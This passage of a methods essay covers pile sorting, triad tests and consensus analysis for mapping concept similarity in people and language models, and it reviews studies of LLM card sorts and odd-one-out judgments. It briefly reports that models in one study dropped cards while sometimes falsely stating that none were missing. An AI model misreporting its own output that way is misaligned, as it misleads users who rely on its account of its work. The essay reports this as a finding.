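| **Fairness** | 3 | – | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Kindness** | 2 | 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Loyalty** | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Obedience** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
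| **Caution** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| **Courage** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 3 |
| **Curiosity** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | – |

Hierarchical clustering first joins the three pairs that everyone kept together: honesty with fairness, loyalty with obedience, and courage with curiosity. Kindness then joins honesty and fairness. Caution is harder to place because it is equally close to the loyalty-obedience and courage-curiosity pairs. The program has to break the tie, often by the order of the items in the file, and the finished tree doesn't show that caution could have gone elsewhere.

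### Lumpers and splitters

Carla made two piles and Boris made five. Researchers call people who make few piles lumpers and people who make many splitters. A simple count of pairings gives lumpers more influence. Of the 23 pairings in the table, 13 come from Carla, seven from Ana and three from Boris.

The imbalance grows quickly with pile size. Ten items make 45 pairs. A lumper who makes two piles of five puts 20 of those pairs together, while a splitter who makes five piles of two puts only 5 together. This share of pairs, 0.44 for the lumper and 0.11 for the splitter, is the height of the sort. Different sorts can have the same height. In Burton's example, which has eight items, A to H, one person piles up A, B, C and D and leaves the rest as singles, while another piles up E, F, G and H and leaves the rest as singles. The heights are equal, but each person separates the items that the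 other puts together.

Burton's remedy is to give more weight to small piles, on the reasoning that two items in a small pile have survived finer distinctions than two items in a large one. If a sorter puts two of $N$ items in the same pile of $n$, their similarity goes up by

$$-\log_2 \frac{n(n-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The fraction is the share of all pairs that lie in that pile. With ten items, a pair in a pile of five scores 2.2 and a pair in a pile of two scores 5.5. The lumper's 20 pairs then add up to about 1.6 times the splitter's five, instead of four times. If the sorter puts the two items in different piles, their similarity changes by the logarithm of the share of pairs that the sorter separated. This lowers the similarity, and lowers it more for lumpers because they separate fewer pairs.

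This breaks the tie for the virtues. Caution scores 2.6 with courage and 2.2 with loyalty, so it joins courage and curiosity. Carla's separation of caution from loyalty counts for more than Ana's separation of caution from courage, because Ana separates most pairs and Carla separates only about half.

Burton tried three weightings on data from 50 psychology students who had sorted names of behaviours. One gave more weight to small piles, one ignored pile size, and one gave more weight to large piles. Under all three, the main division was between friendly and unfriendly behaviours. When large piles counted most, the unfriendly behaviours clumped together, apparently because many students had put them all in a single pile while distinguishing among the friendly ones. When small piles counted most, the unfriendly behaviours spread out and a second dimension appeared, running from egalitarian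 behaviour to dominance and status. Researchers who mix virtues and vices in one deck will probably see a similar clump.

Burton's preferred weighting produced the worst-fitting map. Burton argued that the large-pile weighting fitted well because it had discarded the structure inside the clusters, which is a reason not to choose a map by its fit alone. Blanchard, Aloise and Desarbo, in *Extracting summary piles from sorting task data*, object that the usual analyses all transform the data in arbitrary ways that influence the results. Burton's formula is open to the same objection, so a result that appears under only one weighting is weak.

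Researchers can also reduce the difference between lumpers and splitters while collecting the data. Fixing the number of piles removes most of it, but forces some people to draw distinctions they don't care about. With successive sorts, everybody makes both coarse and fine distinctions, but the interview takes longer. The length hardly matters with a language model, so a researcher can request two piles, then three, and so on up to seven, and see which virtues stay together.

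Lumping also distorts comparisons between two sorts. A common score, the adjusted Rand index, counts the pairs that both sorters put together and corrects for chance:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{shared pairs} - \text{shared pairs expected by chance}}{\text{average number of pairs per sorter} - \text{shared pairs expected by chance}}$$

Ana put 7 of the 28 pairs together and Boris put 3 together, all of which Ana had too. Chance would give 7 × 3/28 = 0.75 shared pairs, so the score is (3 − 0.75)/(5 − 0.75) = 0.53. Boris's sort differs from Ana's only in that he divided two of her piles further. A low score can therefore mean either that two respondents disagree about what goes with what or that one of them stops dividing sooner.

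### What piles leave out

In a single sort, each card goes in only one pile, so a respondent who thinks fairness resembles both honesty and obedience, but sees nothing in common between honesty and obedience, cannot show this. Burton proved that among any three items in one person's sort, the two largest distances are always equal, so no item can lie between two others.

Pile sorts produce intermediate distances only when researchers combine sorts from people who disagree. If one person puts fairness with honesty and another puts it with obedience, fairness ends up between the two on the combined map. This is a serious problem for a study of one language model, because if every run returns the same piles, the matrix will show each pair of concepts as grouped together either in every run or in none.

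Some fieldworkers let a respondent write a second card for an item that belongs in two piles. *Making Sense of Card Sorting* (2005) describes another option, the repeated sort, in which participants re-sort the same cards by a new criterion until they run out of criteria. A respondent might sort the virtues first by whom they benefit and then by how hard they are to practise. This gives several partitions per respondent and shows which groupings depend on a particular criterion.

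Participants in that kind of sort also name each group and state the criterion behind it. The names matter because people can form the same pile for different reasons. Adepegba (2026), in *Card Sorting in the Age of AI*, describes a participant in a sort for a healthcare website who put prescription refills under "things I do every month" instead of "pharmacy services". Without the name, a researcher would see an odd pile and not know the reason for it. *3D Object-Based Card-Sorting* similarly criticizes studies of chemistry students that keep the final groups and ignore how the students arrived at them.

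The wording on the cards can also cause groupings. Adepegba warns that people tend to group "Employee Directory", "Employee Benefits" and "Employee Training" because they share a word. A language model may well do the same, which would be the sorting counterpart of prompt echo. Rewording the cards tests for this better than asking the model to explain its piles, because a model can write a plausible reason for almost any pile.

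The instruction to sort by similarity is ambiguous. People could group a dog with a cat because both are animals, or with a lead because dogs are walked on leads. Psychologists call the first relation taxonomic and the second thematic. When Lawson, Chang and Wills (2017) had people sort everyday objects, 80 of 81 sorted more by theme than by kind. Participants still made many thematic groups when explicitly told to sort by kind.

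### Language models as card sorters

In 2024, Sauro and colleagues at MeasuringU, a user-research company, made the first comparison of a language model's card sort with people's. ChatGPT and 200 people sorted 40 products from the website of the electronics retailer Best Buy. ChatGPT made five categories, the most common number among the people, and put about 68 percent of the products in categories that matched theirs. According to Adepegba, though, people grouped the products by how they used them, while ChatGPT followed the industry's product categories. MeasuringU noted that such concrete items are arguably easy to categorize.

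In *Card Sorting Simulator*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2025) ran a much broader test, using 28 open card sorts that working designers had carried out on real projects with a total of 1,399 participants. The typical study had 34 cards and 34 participants. The researchers used a similarity matrix, scaling and a clustering program to reduce the human sorts in each study to one set of groups, then compared these with groups from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.

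Each prompt had the language model produce results in one of three forms: a separate sort for every simulated participant, a finished similarity matrix, or the single grouping that best represented all the participants. A final version of the single-grouping prompt left out everything about the audience and the study. Only GPT-4o could produce usable output for the first two forms, so the table gives its results.

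| What GPT-4o had to produce | Mutual information | Adjusted Rand index | Matrix correlation | Cards to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sort for each simulated participant | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 19 |
| A similarity matrix | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 12 |
| One aggregate grouping | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 11 |
| One aggregate grouping, no context | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 12 |

Mutual information measures how much knowing a card's group in one grouping narrows down its group in the other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Kuric and colleagues use it as their main score, but it doesn't correct for chance. In a study with 34 cards, dealing them at random into ten equal piles would score about 0.46 against eight human groups. The simulated participants' score of 0.50 is therefore close to chance, and their adjusted Rand index of 0.10 gives a fairer impression. The aggregate grouping is clearly better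 than chance on both scores.

The four language models scored similarly on that task. Claude reached 0.73, Gemini 0.72, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek 0.68 each, and only the gap between Claude and DeepSeek was statistically significant. Agreement with people was higher for simple card labels (0.78) than for complex, technical ones (0.64). These figures are hard to judge because Kuric and colleagues don't report how well two halves of the same human sample would agree. The matrix correlation for a single grouping also can't reach 1, because a table of zeros and ones can't reproduce the gradations in the human table.

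GPT-4o did worst on those gradations. In 5 of the 28 studies, every simulated participant produced an identical sort. In the others, the individual sorts were mostly noise. When GPT-4o wrote the similarity matrix directly, it found some of the strongest clusters but filled in the middling similarities more or less at random. Middling similarities arise when people sort the same card differently, and GPT-4o did not reproduce that variation well.

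GPT-4o wrote all the simulated participants in a single response, with the earlier sorts in view as it wrote the later ones. Separate prompts might have made the participants more varied, but *What Would GPT Click* (2026) casts doubt on this. It tested a different task, predicting where users would click first on a screen, and simulated each person individually. The simulated people chose an average of 1.16 different options per task, so nearly all clicked in the same place. A single prompt about the whole population came closer to the real results, as it did with card sorting.

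In opinion surveys, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) likewise found that simulated respondents can match the overall distribution of answers while being invalid for individuals and subgroups. It recommends reporting the two kinds of accuracy separately and checking individual accuracy against a simple baseline that uses no language model. For card sorts, one such baseline would group cards by shared words. Kuric and colleagues have no such baseline, so some of the agreement they found may come from both people and language models matching keywords.

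GPT-4o also formed different kinds of groups than people did. It created a broad category called "Financial operations" where people made several smaller ones based on which operations they expected to find together. In other studies, it kept a few narrowly related cards separate while people combined them with others by use. Adepegba takes the study to confirm that people sort by use and language models by taxonomy. That may be right, and it fits what Lawson and colleagues found about people, but the evidence is only a handful of examples. Some of the lower scores may also reflect differences in how broadly cards were grouped more than real disagreement.

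Two of the three authors list UXtweak Research as an affiliation. UXtweak, which sells card-sorting software and recruits participants for it, supplied the data and part of the funding. The authors conclude that simulation can supplement human participants but not replace them, which suits both of the company's businesses. The results seem fairly candid, but the card labels are confidential, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

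The language models date from February 2025, and several generations have followed. Some of the trouble was clerical. They dropped cards, sometimes with a false statement that none were missing, and 17 percent of the prompts needed a rerun. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. It is less certain that they reproduce the variety of human sorts, because *What Would GPT Click* found the same uniformity in 2026.

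### A language model's own sort and its prediction of people's

Every prompt in the Card Sorting Simulator told the language model to imagine that it represented the participants. The study therefore measured predictions of human sorts, and it had no condition in which a language model simply grouped the cards. If a researcher asks for a typical shopper's categories and gets the industry's, the prediction is wrong. The same piles would not be an error if the researcher had asked only for a grouping by similarity, and they may be evidence of how the language model organizes the products.

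The scores barely changed when Kuric and colleagues removed the audience information, even in the eight studies that specified demographics. This shows that a little demographic detail didn't improve the predictions, but not that language models produce the same grouping whoever the audience is. Two groupings can score equally if each misplaces about a dozen cards, even if the cards are different. Even without context, the language model was still told to represent participants, so a plain request might have produced different piles.

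*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) used a design that could separate the two. It gave language models the same questionnaire items under a neutral instruction and under an instruction to answer as a typical human, not as an AI, then measured the gap between the answers. For pile sorts, a researcher would run both instructions many times on one deck, shuffling the cards each time, and also have people sort the deck.

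Suppose the language model groups caution with honesty in its plain sorts but with obedience in its predicted sorts, as the human sorters do. This would be good evidence that the plain sorts aren't just predictions of how people sort, because the model could reproduce the human arrangement but didn't use it by default. If the plain and predicted sorts differed no more than two batches of plain sorts do, the experiment couldn't tell them apart. If they differed more than that but the predicted sorts were no closer to the human ones, the instruction might only have called up a stereotype of how people think.

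A language model's groupings come from human writing, so they can be called its "own" only in a modest sense, even if its plain sort differs clearly from the sorts it produces when told whom to imitate. The plain sort, produced without such an instruction, should count as the model's own only to the extent that it stays the same when the wording of the request and the cards changes. A single sort can't establish this because it is one partition under one wording. Unless the prompt is explicit, that sort may be either the model's default grouping or a prediction of how people would group the cards.

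Nobody seems to have published a study in which a language model pile-sorts moral terms, with either kind of instruction. The closest work, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), clusters moral categories from hidden states without requesting a sort. In *Using Concept Mapping to Identify Community Partners’ and Researchers’ Perceptions*, 22 human participants sorted 52 statements about social justice into piles of similar content. A language model could sort the same statements in an afternoon, though 22 people are too few to show precisely where human sorters disagree.

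## Triad tests: similarity read from comparisons of three items

Unlike a single pile sort, a triad test can place fairness between honesty and obedience, because the respondent judges each item several times alongside different items. In the odd-one-out form, the researcher presents three items and the respondent names the one least like the other two. In the usual scoring, which Gatewood gives in *Culture… One Step at a Time*, the two remaining items score 1 as a pair and the other two pairs score 0.

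| Triad | Odd one out | Pair that scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| honesty, fairness, obedience | obedience | honesty–fairness |
| honesty, fairness, caution | caution | honesty–fairness |
| honesty, obedience, caution | honesty | obedience–caution |
| fairness, obedience, caution | caution | fairness–obedience |

Every pair appears in two of the four triads, so halving its total gives a similarity between 0 and 1. Honesty–fairness scores 1, fairness–obedience and obedience–caution each score 0.5, and the other three pairs score 0. These answers from one respondent are enough to place fairness between honesty and obedience.

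In the anchored form, one item is the reference and the respondent chooses which of two others is closer to it, as in "Is honesty more like fairness or obedience?" The reference and the chosen item score 1 as a pair, and the reference and the rejected item score 0. An anchored answer carries less information than an odd-one-out answer. Naming obedience as the odd one out implies that honesty and fairness are the closest of the three pairs, but choosing fairness in the anchored form doesn't show how close fairness is to obedience. But anchored questions have a direction, so "Which is more like honesty?" and "Which is more like fairness?" are separate questions whose answers need not be consistent.

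### What a shorter test loses

The number of possible triads among $n$ items is

$$\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6}$$

A complete set of triads has 56 for eight virtues and 1,330 for 21 items. Gatewood reports that people find the task mildly amusing when the domain is small but quickly lose patience as it grows. The practical limit for a complete set is 8 to 10 items.

A balanced incomplete block design is a selection of triads in which every pair appears equally often. Twenty-one items make 210 pairs and each triad contains three of them, so 70 triads can show each pair once. Some numbers of items allow no such reduction. With eight virtues, a balanced selection needs at least 56 triads, as many as the complete set. Nine virtues need only 12, so adding one could make the interview much shorter.

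The smaller, 70-triad design shows each pair with only one third item, whereas a complete set for 21 items shows it with 19, so a pair's score in the smaller design can depend on which third item it appears with. Suppose honesty and fairness appear only with kindness. A respondent might name honesty as the odd one out, since fairness and kindness both concern how people treat others, and honesty–fairness would score 0. If the third item had been curiosity, the same respondent would probably have named curiosity, and the pair would have scored 1.

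Burton and Nerlove (1976), in *Balanced Designs for Triad Tests*, used nine vegetable names to test how much reliability is lost when fewer triads are shown. Designs that showed each pair once were unreliable, but balanced designs that showed each pair at least twice correlated highly with the complete set. Unbalanced designs did worse than balanced ones. They then tried 15 English kin terms with three showings per pair, which takes 105 triads instead of 455, and again found the results reliable. *Assessing complex belief structures with the triads task* reports high correlations between balanced and complete designs in a very different domain, concepts from open science and digitization. Leaving concepts out of the test also preserved the scores of the rest, but it saved fewer triads. For 21 items, 140 triads (two showings per pair) are therefore a safer minimum than 70 (one showing per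 pair).

A researcher who shortens the test also has to decide who receives which triads. Gatewood recommends giving everyone the same selection to compare informants, and giving each informant a different random selection to compare items. Varying the selection matters more with a language model. If a thousand runs all receive the same 70 triads, each pair of items always appears with the same arbitrary third items, and the extra runs don't correct for their influence. Patience isn't a limit with a language model, and a complete set of 1,330 short prompts is affordable for most studies, so the main reason to shorten the test is to give the model the same triads as people.

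### From choices to a map

With a small domain, the researcher can total the scores in a similarity matrix and scale it as before. With hundreds of items, many pairs rarely or never appear together, so the matrix is mostly empty. The researcher then uses a program that fits the items' positions directly to the choices.

Ordinal embedding does this for anchored judgments. It starts with the items in arbitrary positions and moves them until the observed answers become as probable as possible. In the version that Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, describe, the probability that a respondent judges item $i$ closer to $j$ than to $k$ is

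$$P = f(D_{ik} - D_{ij})$$

where $D$ is the squared distance between two items on the map and $f$ is a rising curve that equals one half at zero. Suppose $f$ is the common logistic curve, and honesty lies at a squared distance of 1 from fairness and 2 from obedience. The respondent then chooses fairness 73 percent of the time. If obedience moves out to a squared distance of 4, the figure rises to 95 percent. Because no answer ever has a probability of zero, a few contradictory answers bend the map without wrecking it. The axes have no meaning of their own, since turning the whole map leaves every distance unchanged.

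Sparse positive similarity embedding, or SPoSE, works from odd-one-out judgments and aims for dimensions that people can interpret. Each item receives a list of weights, none of them negative. To find the similarity $s_{ij}$ of two items, the program multiplies their weights on each dimension and adds the products. The probability that $i$ and $j$ stay together while $k$ is the odd one out is

$$P = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}$$

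Suppose honesty has weights of 2 and 0 on two dimensions, fairness has 1 and 1, and obedience has 0 and 1. The similarity is then 2 between honesty and fairness, 1 between fairness and obedience, and 0 between honesty and obedience. Under the formula, obedience is the odd one out 67 percent of the time, honesty 24 percent and fairness 9 percent.

While the program adjusts the weights to fit the choices, a penalty on their total pushes most of them to zero. Each item ends up with a few positive weights, which a researcher can read as amounts of some property. Researchers have to name the properties themselves by looking at the items with the largest weights, which brings back etic labels.

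Ordinal embedding needs far fewer judgments than the complete set. Studdiford and colleagues used a rule that the number should be at least

$$n \cdot d \cdot \log_2(n)$$

for $n$ items on a map with $d$ dimensions. For 128 items and 30 dimensions, that is 128 × 30 × 7, or about 26,900, out of 341,376 possible triads. The theory behind the rule establishes how the requirement grows, and the exact figure depends on a multiplier that the researcher chooses. (An appendix to the same paper uses another version and arrives at 31,288.) The saving also disappears in small domains. Eight virtues on a two-dimensional map call for 48 judgments by this rule, when the complete set has only 56.

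### The THINGS objects

The largest collection of triad judgments uses THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects with photographs. These objects form 1.06 billion possible triads. Martin Hebart and colleagues showed the photographs to 12,340 people and collected 4.7 million usable odd-one-out judgments, which SPoSE reduced to 66 dimensions.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same triads to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and collected 4.7 million judgments from each. GPT-3.5 took only text, so it received each object's name and a short definition, while Gemini received photographs.

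| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |
| New choices predicted correctly from the dimensions | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Best prediction possible, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects assigned to the right category from the dimensions | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

Guessing would correctly predict 33.3 percent of the choices and about 10 percent of the categories. The judgments of both systems therefore had a great deal of structure, and much of it also appeared in people's judgments, including dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport.

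The matches are looser than one would assume from the counts, because Du and colleagues counted two dimensions as matching if their weights correlated above 0.4. A correlation of 0.4 leaves 84 percent of the variance unshared. Both systems have 66 dimensions because they kept 66 to equal the human number, after finding that predictions stopped improving at around 60.

The mismatches are more informative. People's dimensions included white, red and black, along with shapes such as tubular. GPT-3.5 had no dimensions for colour or shape, perhaps because the task gave it definitions instead of pictures. That doesn't explain why Gemini, which saw photographs, produced some dimensions for shape and texture but none for red or black. The language models also divided some categories more finely than people did, with separate dimensions for vegetables, livestock and frozen treats.

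Du and colleagues caution that people may be able to perceive a difference even when the corresponding dimension is missing from their choices. Everybody can tell a vegetable from a nut, for example. The same caution should apply to language models. GPT-4's colour judgments reproduced the colour wheel, so a system can have knowledge of colour and still not use it to compare a fire engine with a tomato. An odd-one-out test records which properties a respondent relies on when nobody specifies any.

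GPT-3.5 and the first Gemini are several generations old. Du and colleagues found that GPT-4 still differed notably from people on 2,171 triads, but that is too few to show whether GPT-4 had acquired the missing dimensions.

### What makes a language model's judgments human-like

Studdiford and colleagues compared many more systems on fewer objects, using 77 open-weight language models, whose parameters are public, and 128 THINGS objects. They asked each model for 35,000 anchored judgments, each a choice of which of two items was more similar to a third. They withheld a fifth of the answers to check the maps, which left 28,000 per model for fitting, slightly more than their rule required. They then used a Procrustes fit to align each model's map with the human map and calculated $R^2$, the share of the human map's variance that the model's map explained.

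Scores ranged from 0.03 for GPT-J, an early open model, to 0.49 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor, associated with an increase of about 0.13 after Studdiford and colleagues adjusted for the other characteristics they measured. Some models improved much more with instruction tuning, with Qwen2.5-7B rising from 0.10 to 0.46 and Gemma-3-27B from 0.14 to 0.46. Wider internal layers and a longer context, the amount of text a model can take in at once, were also associated with higher scores. The number of parameters had little influence after these adjustments.

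Studdiford and colleagues conclude that later training brings a language model's representations closer to people's. Their data can't exclude the possibility that a model without instruction tuning is bad at answering the question. If it continues the text in some other way, or picks an option for reasons unrelated to meaning, its map will be mostly noise and will score badly even if its concepts are similar to people's.

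One way to separate noise from disagreement is to measure how well a respondent agrees with itself. Du and colleagues did this when they compared similarity matrices for 48 objects. They divided the correlation between a system and people by the reliability of both:

$$\tilde r = \frac{r_{\text{system, people}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{system halves}} \times r_{\text{people halves}}}}$$

The terms under the root are the correlations between two halves of the same respondent's judgments. Suppose a system's judgments correlate with people's at 0.30, the system's two halves correlate at 0.25, and people's two halves correlate at 0.90. The corrected correlation is 0.63, which would mean that the system's concepts are fairly human but its answers are noisy. Studdiford and colleagues' $R^2$ lacks this correction, so some or even most of the effect of instruction tuning could be a gain in reliability.

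FastText, an older method that assigns each word one fixed embedding learned from the text around it, scored notably high even though it can't process questions or follow instructions. Much of what the human map contains must therefore be available from patterns of word use alone. Studdiford and colleagues also included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as a rough upper limit, but several open systems with far lower scores on reasoning benchmarks beat it. Greater ability evidently doesn't guarantee more human-like judgments of similarity. It's unclear why GPT-5.4 fell short, but it may group objects by properties that people ignore.

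The human map also came from a different task. People picked the odd one out among photographs, while the language models answered anchored questions about words. To test whether the fitting method mattered, Studdiford and colleagues fitted one set of human judgments with both SPoSE and ordinal embedding. The two maps agreed almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. This rules out the fitting method as an explanation for differences between the human and model maps, but not the change of question or the change from pictures to words. People and models agreed less on words with several meanings, as one would expect if the change from pictures to words mattered. The 128 objects included a fly, a mouse and a tank, which are all unmistakable in photographs, but the word "mouse" by itself may mean the computer accessory.

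The main findings held when Studdiford and colleagues repeated the study with 213 emotion words, such as dread and love, and instruction tuning had an even larger effect. Virtues are more like emotions than like banjos and lawnmowers, so current models should be able to handle triads of virtues, though the resulting maps may not be human-like.

### Whether similarity is a distance

All these maps assume that "similar" means something definite even when nobody says in what respect. The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected in 1972 that any two things are alike in endlessly many ways. Triads of unrelated words test this assumption well because respondents have no obvious category to fall back on. *Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models* (De Deyne, 2024) reanalyzed an experiment in which 40 people chose the most related pair in each of 100 triads, such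 as hyena, radish and somersault. Their choices were surprisingly consistent, with a correlation above 0.90 between two halves of the group.

De Deyne gave the same triads to GPT-4, which rated every pair from 0 to 20. Its ratings correlated with people's choices at 0.84, compared with 0.52 for word embeddings in earlier work. For triads from a single category, such as fruits or emotions, the correlations were 0.81 for concrete words and 0.77 for abstract ones. GPT-4 is now old, but the result still counters the strongest version of Goodman's objection, since language apparently constrains even remote comparisons. GPT-4 did about as well (0.85) when it rated pairs of unrelated words without a third word, although Suresh and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3's conceptual structure changed from task to task.

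Tversky's objection to treating similarity as distance is harder to meet, because it applies even when people agree. Distances are symmetric, and a direct route is never longer than a detour, but human similarity judgments can break both rules. Tversky found that people judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. Jamaica resembles Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba resembled the Soviet Union in its politics, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union had little in common. When people picked the country most similar to Austria, their preference between Sweden and Hungary also depended on whether the third option was Poland or Norway.

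Tversky proposed comparing features instead of positions. If item $a$ has the set of features $A$ and item $b$ has $B$, then

$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

The first term counts the features that $a$ and $b$ share, and the others subtract the features that only $a$ has and those that only $b$ has. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the distinctive features of the item in the subject position reduce similarity more than those of the other item. People knew fewer distinctive things about North Korea than about China, so the model subtracts less for "North Korea is like China" than for "China is like North Korea."

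Defenders of maps kept the geometry and added to it. Robert Nosofsky, for example, argued that many asymmetries come from properties of single items, such as prominence, and that the similarity left after allowing for these is symmetric. Other models let context stretch or shrink the dimensions, so that politics counts for more in one comparison and geography in another. These additions can account for most of Tversky's examples, but they require researchers to estimate more quantities.

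SPoSE avoids part of the objection because its similarities aren't distances. In the example above, fairness resembles both honesty and obedience while those two have a similarity of zero, just as with Jamaica, Cuba and the Soviet Union. But $s_{ij}$ always equals $s_{ji}$, so SPoSE can't represent asymmetry. Odd-one-out questions can't reveal asymmetry either, because they have no direction. SPoSE's dimensions captured 95 percent of what was predictable in people's choices among the THINGS objects, but that result therefore doesn't answer Tversky on asymmetry.

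A researcher can test for asymmetry with anchored questions by using each item in a triad as the anchor once. Suppose a language model answers that honesty is more like fairness than obedience, that obedience is more like honesty than fairness, and that fairness is more like obedience than honesty. If similarity is symmetric, the first two answers make honesty and fairness the closest pair and fairness and obedience the most distant, which contradicts the third answer. No symmetric map can reproduce circular answers like these. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular, so random answers would be circular a quarter of the time. If the model's rate is close to zero, a symmetric map does little harm. If circular answers recur when the researcher repeats the questions with the options in both orders, they are evidence of real asymmetry.

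Ku and colleagues point out that Tversky's critique is also relevant to AI systems, since they represent information as points in a high-dimensional space. A language model's answers still need not behave like distances, because the model computes each answer from the whole prompt.

Context influences the answers in a triad test, which is both the test's strength and its weakness. The third item gives the respondent a reason to notice one property over another. Averaging over many third items evens out these influences, but the average still depends on which items are in the domain. If a researcher adds cruelty and greed to the eight virtues, honesty and obedience will stay together in more triads, and their measured similarity will rise even though the respondent's opinion of them hasn't changed.

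### The order of the options

A respondent may also choose an item because of its position. Suppose a researcher uses every triad of the eight virtues, with the items in each triad listed alphabetically, and a language model slightly tends to name the last item. Obedience comes last in all 21 of its triads, so the model will name it as the odd one out too often. Obedience will then stand apart from the other virtues on the finished map, and the researcher could mistake this effect of position for a finding about obedience.

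Gatewood advises shuffling both the sequence of triads and the order of items within each one. If a respondent tends to choose by position, shuffling spreads that habit evenly over the items, so it produces noise instead of a false pattern. The noise can still distort comparisons between systems. A language model that always picked the first option would produce a map with no structure and score near zero for human-likeness, whatever its concepts were. Position habits are thus another possible reason why systems without instruction tuning did badly in Studdiford and colleagues' comparison.

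Counterbalancing removes the effect of item order instead of spreading it across triads. Three items have six possible orders, so the researcher presents each triad six times and averages the results, as De Deyne did with GPT-4. In the anchored form, each item serves as the anchor twice, once for each order of the other two, which also makes six prompts. Either way, the eight virtues require 336 prompts.

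Averaging, however, can hide the effect of order. An honesty–fairness score of 0.5 could mean that the language model's answer flips with the order, or that its answers are split regardless of order. A researcher should therefore report how often the answer stays the same across all six orders, and how often the model chooses each position. These figures would help interpret the results of Du and colleagues, who ran GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.01. Repeated answers should be nearly identical at that setting, yet the best possible accuracy in predicting the model's choices was only 65 percent. Varying the order between repeats could produce such a figure, but Du and colleagues describe no step to control or measure order.

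De Deyne, and Studdiford and colleagues, both gave each triad in a separate prompt so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. The reply formats differed across studies. De Deyne had GPT-4 reason step by step before rating, Studdiford and colleagues allowed only the name of an item, and Du and colleagues requested the answer first and an explanation afterwards. No one has shown that these formats give the same structure, so differences between the studies' results may come partly from the formats.

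Wording can change what the respondent compares. De Deyne also had GPT-4 rate pairs under two instructions, one about relatedness and one about strict similarity, as between synonyms. In the prompts' examples, cold and hot scored 19 out of 20 for relatedness but 4 for similarity. Both sets of ratings helped predict people's choices. Relatedness was more useful for the unrelated words, and similarity was more useful for concrete words from one category. For virtues, the choice of instruction could decide the result. Courage and caution, for example, are closely related because each limits the other, but few people would call them similar.

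## Consensus analysis: inferring shared answers and each informant's knowledge

Adding up pile sorts or triad answers gives every informant equal weight, although some people know a domain much better than others. To give the better informants more weight, an ethnographer has to know who they are, but in an unfamiliar culture there is no answer key to score them against. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate each informant's knowledge using only how often informants agree with one another. The University of Manchester's *Cultural consensus analysis* compares this to losing the key to a test and recovering it from the answers.

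Consensus analysis rests on the idea that people who know a subject agree because they know the right answers, while the guesses of people who don't know it vary. Tennis players, for example, should agree about the rules of tennis more than non-players do. Boster had already found a related pattern by leading Aguaruna people in Peru through gardens and asking them to name the manioc plants. Those who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when Boster repeated the test.

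### From agreement to competence

The original consensus model handles questions with a fixed number of possible answers, such as true-false statements, and makes three assumptions. Common truth means that one answer key applies to every informant. Local independence means that informants' answers are related only through their knowledge of that key, so nobody confers, copies or shares a misconception. Repeated runs of one language model are especially likely to violate this assumption. Homogeneity of items means that each informant has the same competence, $D$, on every question. The basic version also assumes that informants who don't know an answer guess evenly among the $L$ options.

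An informant's chance of answering correctly is therefore

$$D + \frac{1-D}{L}$$

On questions with five options, an informant with a competence of 0.7 knows 70 percent of the answers and guesses a fifth of the rest correctly, for an expected score of 76 percent.

Now take two informants, $i$ and $j$. With probability $D_iD_j$, both know the answer and so give the same one. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and a guess matches the other person's answer one time in $L$. The probability that they match is

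$$M = D_iD_j + \frac{1-D_iD_j}{L}$$

The researcher can observe $M$, so the useful form is the inverse:

$$D_iD_j = \frac{LM-1}{L-1}$$

The agreement between two informants gives only the product of their competences, which isn't enough to separate them. Adding a third informant makes it possible, because three people form three pairs, which give three products. Suppose three informants judge a long series of true-false statements about what people in their village admire.

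| Pair | Match rate | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| First and third | 0.815 | 0.63 |
| Second and third | 0.78 | 0.56 |

Multiplying the first informant's two products and dividing by the third gives 0.72 × 0.63/0.56 = 0.81, the square of that informant's competence. The first informant's competence is therefore 0.9, and dividing 0.72 and 0.63 by 0.9 gives 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two.

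Real match rates include sampling error. With 40 questions, a rate near 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, and correcting for guessing doubles that margin. Competence estimates from three people and a short questionnaire are therefore rough.

### From competence to answers

Suppose the first of the three informants answers true to the statement "People here admire caution" and the other two answer false. Their competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give them chances of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 of being right on a true-false question. If the shared answer is true, only the first informant is right, and the probability of these three answers is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.01425. If the shared answer is false, the probability is 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.03825.

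Bayes' theorem turns these into the probability of each possible answer. If true and false were equally likely beforehand, then

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{0.01425}{0.01425+0.03825} \approx 0.27$$

The best estimate is that people in the village don't admire caution, but it is far from certain.

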